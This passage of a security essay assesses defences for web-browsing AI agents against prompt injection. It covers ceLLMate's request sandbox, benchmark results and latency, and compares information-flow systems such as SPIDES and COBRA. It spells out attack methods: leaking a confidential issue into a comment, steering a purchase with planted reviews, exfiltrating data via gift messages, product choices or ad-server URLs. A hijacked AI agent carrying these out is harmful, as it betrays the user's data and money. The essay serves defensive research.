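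WASP measures attack success in two ways. A language model judges whether the attack diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was reached. Attacks diverted OpenAI's o1 in 85.7% of cases but reached their goal in only 16.7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 58.3% and 6.0%. Hijacked agents often clicked the wrong thing or drifted back to the user's task, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". The agents were also bad at ordinary work, and the best of them, o1, scored only 21% on a set of standard tasks for the same two sites.

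WASP's attacks reached their goal in at most 6.0% of cases against every model except o1. Most attacks already failed without a sandbox, so a low success rate with one would have proved little. Those models are now old, and *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that WASP's original attacks no longer succeed against recent models. The team had to strengthen the attacks before testing its own defence. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Heads of Security* (2026) reports results on its 84 cases.

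### Twelve scripts in place of an agent

Meng and colleagues therefore left the language model out of the test. They took WASP's two GitLab user tasks and wrote 12 scripts that carry out the attacker's goals directly, as a completely hijacked agent would if it never made a mistake. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts.

This is a sensible way to test a sandbox meant to work even when the attacker fully controls the agent. A script that goes straight for its goal is a harder test than o1, which often got lost. The result also doesn't depend on how easily a particular model can be hijacked.

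Only three of the 12 goals require the agent to open the attacker's address, to deliver an access token, a deploy token or a list of the project's contributors. The agent can complete the other nine without leaving GitLab, so limiting which websites it can visit wouldn't stop them. One of the nine adds a webhook that makes GitLab's server notify the attacker about new comments, so the user's browser never contacts the attacker.

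The test supports a specific claim. Let R(g) be the requests that an attacker's goal *g* needs, and P the requests that the policy permits. ceLLMate should stop the attack whenever the goal needs at least one request that isn't permitted:

R(g) ⊄ P

The scripts confirm this for 12 attacker goals, all far from what the user asked for. For example, adding a thumbs-up to an issue doesn't require permission to delete a project. Meng and colleagues concede that an attack succeeds if everything the attacker wants to do is already permitted.

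For the sandbox to be useful, the user's task *t* must also satisfy the opposite condition, that the policy permits everything it needs:

R(t) ⊆ P

Meng and colleagues did not measure whether an agent could still finish the user's task inside the sandbox. A sandbox that blocked every request would also have stopped all 12 scripts. WASP checks this because an agent could otherwise get a perfect security score by doing nothing, but the check needs an agent that attempts the task.

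*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call named functions, shows that a defence can block every attack in a fixed set yet miss other attacks and make the agent less useful. With no defence, fixed attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time. A detector called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time against the defended agent.

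ceLLMate probably does less damage than that on GitLab, because it appears to let through requests that the sitemap doesn't list. The timing test gives some support for this, since GitLab's pages loaded fully with the sandbox on. But a pattern in the sitemap that is too broad could still block something a task needs, and nobody has reported how often this happens.

The scripts also can't show what a live agent does after a block. It might give up, or it might look for another way, like the agent that reached Hacker News through DuckDuckGo. GitLab has more than one way to edit a file in the browser, and these may send different requests, so a script that tries one doesn't show whether the sitemap covers the others. The same team wrote the sitemap and ran the attacks, so the test was unlikely to reveal dangerous actions they had overlooked.

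The paper's abstract says that ceLLMate's policies "block prompt injection attacks in the WASP benchmark", but the team tested only 12 of the 21 goals, on one of the two sites, with no model reading an injected page. It would be more accurate to say that ceLLMate blocked the actions that WASP's GitLab attackers want. The later COBRA test provides some of the missing evidence, since it stopped attacks on both sites using ceLLMate's sitemaps. But COBRA also blocks unlisted requests, so its result doesn't carry over directly to ceLLMate.

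### How much slower GitLab's pages load

Meng and colleagues timed a program as it made 11 navigations on GitLab, from the first request until everything on the last page had loaded. They ran 30 trials without ceLLMate and 30 with each of three sizes of lookup table. GitLab documents about 190 functions, so a table with 200 entries roughly represents a complete sitemap. The other two sizes represent a coarser and a finer sitemap.

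| Entries in the table | Average time for 11 navigations | Increase | Added per navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 13.93 s | n/a | n/a |
| 100 | 14.94 s | 7.25% | 92 ms |
| 200 | 15.35 s | 10.2% | 129 ms |
| 300 | 16.02 s | 15.0% | 190 ms |

The last column is the added time divided by 11. For 200 entries, the paper lists an increase of 10.10%, but the increase calculated from its times is 10.2%. ceLLMate used about 25 MB of memory at every table size, while a modern web application typically uses hundreds of megabytes.

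A person would hardly notice a delay of 92 milliseconds, but it is odd that the delay doubles as the table grows, because a program can look up an exact address in about the same time whether a table has 100 entries or 300. The extension probably compares each request with the entries one at a time, because many entries contain asterisks, which an ordinary lookup can't match. This is an inference from the timings, which Meng and colleagues don't explain.

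A straight line fitted to the three results gives a fixed delay of about 39 milliseconds per navigation, plus about 49 milliseconds for every 100 entries. If each page sent 50 requests, the second figure would come to about 0.01 milliseconds per comparison, which is plausible for matching text patterns. The fit is rough because it rests on three averages, and the paper doesn't show how much the trials varied.

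If the explanation is right, a better index would remove most of the growth in delay. The extension could sort the entries by website and method, then arrange the address patterns in a tree with one branch for each part of the path. Web frameworks use similar trees to find the function that handles a request. The number of comparisons would then depend mostly on the length of the address. With 300 entries, this could save up to about 150 of the 190 milliseconds. The fixed delay would remain, since Chrome would still have to wait for the extension's answer.

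The delay could be longer on other sites. A shopping page full of pictures and advertisements may send several times as many requests as a GitLab page, and the extension has to check them all. A task that uses three large sites would also need a table with entries for all three. Extending the straight line to 600 entries gives a delay of about 330 milliseconds per navigation, although 600 entries is far outside the range Meng and colleagues tested.

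### Delays outside the measurement

The timing test starts after the user has approved a policy, so it leaves out the time spent choosing one. ceLLMate makes one call to a language model to find the websites a task needs, then another for each website to choose its policies. A task that moves items from a Gmail list to an Amazon cart therefore needs three calls before the agent can start. If each call took three seconds and they ran one after another, the user would wait nine seconds, more than four times the delay that the largest table added over all 11 navigations. The two policy calls could run at the same time, cutting the wait to about six seconds.

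The user then has to read the approval box, which may take only a few seconds, but they have to be there to do it. If they schedule an agent to check prices every night, the task can't start until they approve its permissions, unless ceLLMate lets them reuse an earlier approval.

The revised paper also describes two features that were only planned in the first version. One is an optional counter that can limit the agent to a single order, which prevents the second $49 purchase. The other, a small proxy between the agent and the browser, slows down rapid actions that change something. It is a temporary substitute for browser lockout, meant to give the page time to show the new total before the agent places an order.

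The timing figures are the same in both versions of the paper, so they presumably don't include the counter or the proxy. The counter should add almost no delay, but the proxy has to make the agent wait long enough for a slow website to update. An agent that fills a cart with 20 items could lose far more time to the proxy than to the request checks. Timing navigations also doesn't test the price rule, which takes more work than a table lookup.

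### Whether the model's response time hides the delay

Meng and colleagues argue that the model's response time masks the delay from checking requests, but they don't report that response time. In one sense the claim is wrong, because the agent usually has to wait for the page to load before the model can look at it, so the two delays add up. The sandbox's delay would disappear only if the agent's runtime waited for a fixed time after each action and the page finished loading within that time.

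The claim is more convincing if it means the delay is small compared with the rest of the task. In the 20-task test of Prismata, published in July 2026, the undefended agent's model calls took about 1,650 seconds, or 82 per task. If such a task involved 11 navigations, ceLLMate's largest table would add 2.1 seconds, or about 2.5% of the model-call time.

Faster models would make the delay more noticeable. The next table assumes that each step loads one page in about 1.27 seconds, the time GitLab's pages took to load without ceLLMate. The model times are only examples.

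| Model time per step | Increase with 100 entries | Increase with 300 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 seconds | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | 5.2% | 10.8% |

Most users would probably accept even the longest of these delays in exchange for the protection, so speed is not a strong argument against checking requests. The policy choice and the approval box are more likely to annoy people, and Meng and colleagues report no timings for either.

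### What a stronger test would need

A stronger test would run current agents on real tasks, with the sandbox on and off, and count how often the agent finishes the user's task, how often the attacker succeeds, and how often the sandbox blocks a request the task needed. Nikolić and colleagues did much of this for their own defence, which hides untrusted parts of a page from the agent. They ran three agents with and without the defence on ten websites they had built and on a copy of GitLab. With the defence, the agents completed about as many tasks on the ten websites as without it, and slightly fewer on GitLab. The cost per task on the ten websites rose by between 5% and 84%.

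Tests should include vague tasks. In AutoDojo's banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent and 13.9% when the user specified everything. ceLLMate is designed for clear requests and rejects many vague ones, so a test with only clear requests would miss both the attacks that are harder to stop and the inconvenience to users whose requests are rejected.

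The attacks also need to adapt to the defence. *MUZZLE*, which presents an automated system for attacking web agents, criticises earlier evaluations for using fixed templates and hand-picked injection points. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tailored the attacks to each defence in their own benchmark, which had 180 attack pages across ten websites. For each combination of page and defence, a model spent up to ten rounds looking for a better attack. They then ran the chosen attack three times, which gave 540 runs for each defence and type of agent.

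An adaptive attacker facing ceLLMate would look for a request that achieves the goal and that the policy allows, such as one to an unlisted address or one that edits a file in a second way. Better wording of the attack would help little once the attacker controls the agent. In a test, the people who write the sitemap should not know in advance which actions the attacker will try.

### Chrome's synthetic web

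In November 2026, Google described an environment that could support much of this. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains how Chrome's engineers test auto browse on thousands of simulated websites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe sites. A test works like this:

1. The agent opens a real address, such as www.youtube.com, in a copy of Chrome that runs in isolation.
2. The environment captures the connection before it reaches the internet and sends it to a local proxy.
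3. The proxy creates a certificate for that address, which this copy of Chrome accepts because the engineers have told it to trust the proxy's certificates.
4. The proxy returns a simulated site, which may contain an attack.

Every run starts from the same clean state, so a purchase in one run can't affect the next. The real address matters because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Obviously fake addresses and sites that felt unfinished both made models more likely to suspect one, so the engineers use a group of AI agents to build simulated sites with working carts and checkouts. A person describes what users should be able to do, one agent writes a specification, another writes the code, and others look for faults.

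Engineers can place an injection in a page's text, its images, the labels meant for screen readers or the tools it offers through WebMCP, at any step of a task. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) adds that the engineers originally selected the attack with an extra parameter in the page's address, but models often noticed the parameter, so the engineers now use a request header. The system generates more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times as many as an engineer can write and test by hand. The number of variants doesn't show how different they are or how many work.

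Mirror Dimension would need changes before it could test a request-level sandbox properly. A rule that names www.amazon.com would still apply, because the agent uses real addresses. But an AI-built shop might send its orders to `/api/checkout`, while ceLLMate's sitemap lists `/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*`. ceLLMate would let the order through as an unlisted request, so the test would reveal a fault in the simulation rather than the sandbox. The testers would have to write a sitemap for each simulated site or make the site reproduce the real one's requests.

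WASP's copy of GitLab avoids this problem because it runs GitLab's own software, which anyone can install. Amazon and most banks don't release their software, so those companies can best test a sandbox against their sites' real requests without risking real accounts.

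## Attacks that use only permitted requests, and the case for tracking information

ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripted attacks on GitLab because each one needed a request that the user's task did not. For that test, its model had picked permission to read GitLab issues and to write to them. An attacker can choose a goal that needs nothing else. Suppose the user's project has a confidential issue about a security hole that nobody has fixed yet. Text planted in a public issue could get the agent to open the confidential one and paste its contents into a public comment. The agent has only read issues and written a comment, so ceLLMate lets every request through.

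Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate does not examine the content of comments, and they leave attacks that exploit this to narrower policies, checks by the website, or other defences.

A narrower policy would work for the tasks in the test. The user's prompt gives the address of one issue, so a policy could permit access only to that issue. One of the prompts also dictates the comment, "we are working on it", so a rule could require that exact text. Neither limit would suit a user who asks the agent to read all the open issues and answer each one, because nobody knows in advance what the answers should say.

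### Harmful comments on a forum

Meng and colleagues left WASP's forum out of their attack test. They explain in a footnote that the attacker's goals there are mainly phishing and harassment, where the action is legitimate and only the content is harmful. Evtimov and colleagues list a more varied set of goals. The table below assumes that the user asked for a comment on a post and that the forum's sitemap lists each kind of action separately.

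| Attacker's goal on the forum | Goals | Within a policy that permits comments? |
|---|---|---|
| Post an insulting comment | 2 | Yes |
| Send a private message advertising a credit-score scheme | 1 | No |
| Downvote a post | 1 | No |
| Create a misleading post | 1 | No |
| Delete the user's post | 1 | No |
| Change the email address on the user's account | 1 | No |
| Open the attacker's address with private data in it | 2 | No |

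ceLLMate should therefore stop seven of the nine attacks during this task, so the forum would have been a useful test. If the user had asked for an upvote instead, ceLLMate could block the insulting comments but might let the downvote through, because a site may use one request for both and put the direction of the vote in the body.

The two insulting comments are the difficult cases because an insult and a friendly reply use the same request with different text, so a rule about actions either allows both or blocks both.

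### The wrong coffee maker for $49

The $50 limit on Amazon orders has the same weakness. An attacker could sell a bad coffee maker for $49 and plant a review on a better product's page with instructions for the agent to buy the bad one, and the order would still be within the limit.

A narrower policy would stop this if the user had named an exact model. The order request contains the item's identifier, so a rule could check that it matches the model the user named. If the user leaves the choice to the agent, a rule could at most require that the item be a coffee maker. The extension could also pause before the order, ask the user to approve the chosen product, and then permit only that product's identifier. This would help if the user knew enough to reject the bad one.

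An attacker can also succeed without planting an instruction. If the agent plans to buy the top-rated coffee maker, an advertisement disguised as the top-rated result may be enough to mislead it. Meng and colleagues say ceLLMate "explicitly neutralizes" this attack, called branch steering. But it does so only when the attacker's path ends in a request that the policy forbids, and in this example the agent sends only permitted requests.

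Zingrillo and colleagues' tests of COBRA, which adds a separate planner to a modified ceLLMate, show that checking the action and the destination isn't enough. In 26 of their attacks, the agent performed an authorised action at an authorised destination, but with a value that the attacker had changed. All 26 succeeded when the team switched off only COBRA's limits on values, and none succeeded with the limits on. The team designed these attacks to need that protection, so the 100% success rate is little guide to how common they would be. ceLLMate's conditional policies can also limit values, but only those that a policy's author thought of and the user's prompt supplies.

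### Private data in a permitted field

An attacker can also use a permitted action to send data out. Amazon lets buyers attach a gift message to an order, and a marketplace seller who ships the order would presumably see it. A seller could plant instructions for the agent to buy a $49 item and list the user's recent purchases in the gift message. The $50 policy has no rule about gift messages. ceLLMate also lets the message through if it is sent in a request that the sitemap doesn't list.

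A policy that forbids gift messages unless the user asks for one would stop this with almost no inconvenience to the user. But fields that don't hold text can also carry information. A seller with 1,000 products at $49 could number them from 000 to 999 and have the agent buy the one that matches the last three digits of the user's phone number. This takes a lot of effort to leak three digits, and ceLLMate's optional limit of one order would prevent the agent from leaking more the same way. Still, a rule can't close every such channel without also removing the agent's freedom to choose a product.

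### Data sent to an advertising server

The sample allowlist for Amazon includes `*.amazon-adsystem.com`, which covers every server under an advertising domain. A hijacked agent could put the user's recent purchases in a URL under that domain and open it, and ceLLMate would allow the request.

The data would first reach the company that runs the server. If that company is Amazon, it already has the user's purchases. The attacker would benefit only if the advertising system passed information from the address on to advertisers, much as Google's search reports did in the attack by Trail of Bits. It is unclear whether Amazon's system does this. If the server redirected the agent to an advertiser's own website, ceLLMate would block that second request because the website isn't on the allowlist.

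This case is the easiest of the three to fix. The developers could stop permitting the advertising domain, since people can shop without the advertisements. Or they could permit pictures and scripts from the domain but block the agent from opening any of its addresses as a page. Chrome gives extensions the type of each request, so an extension could enforce that rule.

### Why the source of the data matters

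Narrower policies work when somebody can describe a legitimate request in advance, but often nobody can. An agent that answers customers' questions writes a different reply each time, and a request filter cannot detect whether a sentence in the reply came from the product manual or from another customer's private message, because the request looks the same either way. A system that recorded where the agent got the sentence could distinguish the two cases.

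It would also need fewer rules. One rule that a stranger's text may not cause a purchase covers the bad coffee maker, the disguised advertisement and tricks not yet invented, while the $50 limit covers only those that lead to purchases over $50. This is the main attraction of information-flow control, which tracks the data that influenced an action.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how such systems use labels. Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and it also has a set of permitted readers. When an agent combines *x* and *y* into *z*, the result gets the stricter of each label:

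- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted;
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The system lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and lets it send data only to people allowed to read it.

Applied simply, these rules would make an agent nearly useless. Once it had read one product review, all its later decisions would count as untrusted, and it could no longer buy anything without asking.

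CaMeL and Fides avoid this by splitting the work between a planner and a second, quarantined model that cannot act. Foerster and colleagues later adapted this split for agents that operate a computer. The planner receives only a named variable in place of an email's contents. It can pass the variable to a tool or have the quarantined model answer a question about it. In CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program before any data arrives. In Fides, it chooses one action at a time and may read a variable's contents, but if it does, its later decisions count as untrusted.

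These designs have a reputation for making agents less useful. According to Kolluri and colleagues, agents with such protection completed up to 30% fewer tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call named functions. But they argue that this comparison is unfair because a careful user of an unprotected agent would have to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that agents finished without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way and Fides finished 50.1%. Prudentia, the team's own version of Fides, gives the planner information about the labels and rules so that it can avoid violations, and finished 59.1%. Tracking can thus reduce interruptions, at least compared with requiring approval for every consequential action.

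Prudentia also stopped every attack in WASP without asking the user for anything, but WASP's tasks are easy for flow control because an agent can comment on or upvote a post without reading it. Nikolić and colleagues noticed the same problem with WASP's GitLab task and wrote a harder one, in which the agent has to read the issue and post one reply if it mentions critical data loss and a different reply if it doesn't. Flow control is much harder to apply when the right action depends on a stranger's text.

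### How SPIDES labels a page

*SPIDES*, an October 2026 paper by a mostly Microsoft team, applies this approach to browser agents. It criticises ceLLMate for not tracking whether untrusted or confidential content influenced an allowed request. This is accurate, since Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate does not attempt such tracking. However, the SPIDES team did not run ceLLMate in its experiments. More than half of the team's attacks cross from one website to another, and ceLLMate would block those that lead to a site outside the user's task.

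SPIDES needs labels for web pages. The user keeps a list of websites whose operators they trust, and can have accounts only on those sites. These operators label DOM elements as trusted or untrusted and specify who may read them. A shop might label its reviews as untrusted, and the user's saved card as readable only by the user and the shop. An unlabeled element inherits its parent's label. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

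The agent doesn't see the page itself. It sees a snapshot, a text outline of the page that the automation tool Playwright produces. SPIDES replaces parts of the outline with variables, so the page for a coffee maker might look like this:

```
- heading "Coffee maker, $49"
- paragraph "Latest review: [var_2]"
- paragraph "[var_3]"
```

Here `var_2` holds the review and `var_3` holds the saved card. Playwright often merges several page elements into one line, so the team modified it to label each stretch of text separately. The words "Latest review" can therefore stay visible beside the hidden review.

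The agent can have a quarantined model process a variable and return the answer as another variable. The agent can also read a variable itself. If it reads the review, its later decisions become untrusted. Its decisions stay trusted after it reads the card number, but there are limits on where it may send data, because anything it writes afterwards might contain that number.

### The rules for clicks and typing

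Foerster and colleagues had argued in January that rules about data flow need tools with a clear meaning, which clicks lack. They expected any data-flow defence for agents that operate a screen to be probabilistic. SPIDES avoids this problem by judging a click by the website it acts on, so it doesn't need to work out what the button does.

| What the agent wants to do | When SPIDES allows it without asking |
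|---|---|
| Look at a page | Always |
| Click, submit a form or open an address on a listed site | If no untrusted data influenced the agent or the input |
| Do the same on an unlisted site | If no untrusted data influenced it, or if the site may read all the data involved |
| Type without submitting, on any site | If no untrusted data influenced it, or if the site may read all the data involved |
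| Run its own code in a page | Never |

In most other cases, SPIDES prompts the user. The "or" in the third and fourth rows lets a user move private data to a new site on purpose. If no stranger's text influenced the agent, SPIDES treats the transfer as intended by the user.

The rules stop the direct-message attack that copies a user's recovery address into a public profile on the same site. SPIDES lets the agent type the address into the profile but withholds the click on "Save changes" because the message influenced that click. The address leaked in all 25 runs with SOPGuard and in none of the 25 runs with SPIDES.

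The Amazon cases would have similar results if Amazon labelled its pages. The agent could type the user's purchases into a gift message, but it would need approval to place the order once planted text had influenced the agent. It would also need approval to open an address on the advertising server, unless Amazon had named that server as a permitted reader.

SPIDES handles the case of the bad coffee maker less well. If the user asks for the best-reviewed model, the choice has to depend on reviews, which are untrusted, so SPIDES asks the user to approve it. On a marketplace, sellers also write the product names and descriptions. If an operator correctly labelled those as untrusted too, the agent could do little without asking the user.

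### What the tests of SPIDES found

The team tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 connected websites it built for the purpose, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. The team assumed a very strong attacker. In the 50 attacks that relied on planted instructions, as soon as the instructions reached the main model, the team replaced the model's choice with the attacker's sequence of actions. The other six attacks planted false data for the agent to rely on.

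SPIDES blocked every attack with all five models. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, and 5% to 7% succeeded against Nikolić and colleagues' defence, which hides untrusted parts of the page. All the successful attacks on Nikolić and colleagues' defence used false data. That defence stops planted instructions, but its quarantined model can return a number or a choice directly to the main model, and the attacker may have influenced that value.

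The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed. It combines the paper's separate results for 41 tasks whose steps did not depend on untrusted or private data and 15 tasks whose steps did.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES | Hiding untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
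| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |

The GPT models and Sonnet 5 did 5 to 11 percentage points worse with SPIDES than without any defence. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES, partly because Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some tasks that contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that text from the main model. Token costs roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42.

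These completion rates depend on a cooperative user. SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and all were granted in the test. In the attack tests, the simulated user refused every request that the attacker had influenced. Real people are less reliable, as the research on permission boxes and browser warnings found. A user who approves about two requests per task all day will probably approve an attack at some point.

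MicroNet's labels were also correct, because the team that built the websites wrote them. The tests therefore don't show what happens when labels are wrong.

### Labels, lost tasks and changes to the agent

Wrong labels seem likely in practice. On a listed site, SPIDES treats an element as trusted and public unless the operator has marked it or something that contains it. If a developer adds a comment section and forgets the label, strangers' comments are treated as trusted and public, like the site's own text. As with a missing entry in a ceLLMate sitemap, nothing visibly breaks. SPIDES compares the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But screen-reader users may complain about a wrong description, while a missing security label may go unnoticed until an attack. A model could infer the labels, as Prismata does, but its mistakes would then undermine the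 guarantee.

Tracking also handles some useful tasks badly because their steps come from untrusted data, as when a user wants the agent to follow a stranger's bug report. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of CaMeL and Fides. Kolluri and colleagues let the user "endorse" such data. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But that approval also covers any planted instruction the user failed to notice.

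SPIDES also has to control what the agent sees, so it needs its own agent software: a modified Playwright and an agent that works from text outlines. Agents that use screenshots can't use it as it stands. Google or OpenAI could build something similar into their own products, but a company's security team could not add it to those products from outside. ceLLMate needs no such changes to the agent.

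### Combining the two

Information-flow control and request filtering each supply something the other lacks. SPIDES has to treat every click on a listed site as potentially serious, because it doesn't know which one deletes an account and which one opens a menu. A sitemap contains that information. A combined system could send a request if:

the policy permits it, *and* either the request is harmless or no untrusted data influenced the agent.

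An agent that had read a review could then keep browsing the shop without approval and would need it only to place the order. This would probably require far fewer approvals, though nobody has tested it. Somebody would still have to decide which requests are harmless, since even a read-only request can carry stolen data in its URL.

The filter would also catch problems that tracking misses. Kolluri and colleagues point out that flow control doesn't prevent a model's own mistakes. If an agent misreads the task and tries to buy a $500 coffee maker, SPIDES would allow the order because no attacker influenced it, but a $50 limit would block it. If a developer forgets to label the reviews, the filter still stops a hijacked agent from changing the delivery address when the policy forbids it. SPIDES also checks only the immediate target of a click, so if a script on the page contacts another server,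 only the filter checks that request.

The combination would make ceLLMate depend on the agent, because the agent's software would have to report whether untrusted data had influenced it. A cruder version could avoid this by having the extension treat the agent as influenced once it opens a page with text from other users, and ask the user for approval before any serious action after that. Nearly every product page has reviews, so the extension would ask before nearly every purchase. Many people would accept that, but not a request for approval before every GitLab comment.

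COBRA comes closest so far to combining request limits with information tracking, because it also checks the source of important values, such as a payee. It accepts a value from the user's request or from a source that the plan authorises, and rejects the same value if it comes only from untrusted content. If no acceptable source exists, COBRA asks the user during planning. Of 33 attacks aimed at this check, 55% succeeded with it off and none with it on.

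COBRA completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the earlier two-model design by Foerster and colleagues. This suggests that the request limits reduce performance only slightly once an agent already has a separate planner. The earlier design is a weak baseline, though, because it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks.

Even a complete combination would not help much with fake reviews. If a user wants the best-reviewed coffee maker and an attacker has written fifty glowing reviews of a bad one, the agent has to rely on the attacker's data to do what the user asked. The system can ask the user for approval, but the user may read the same reviews and agree.
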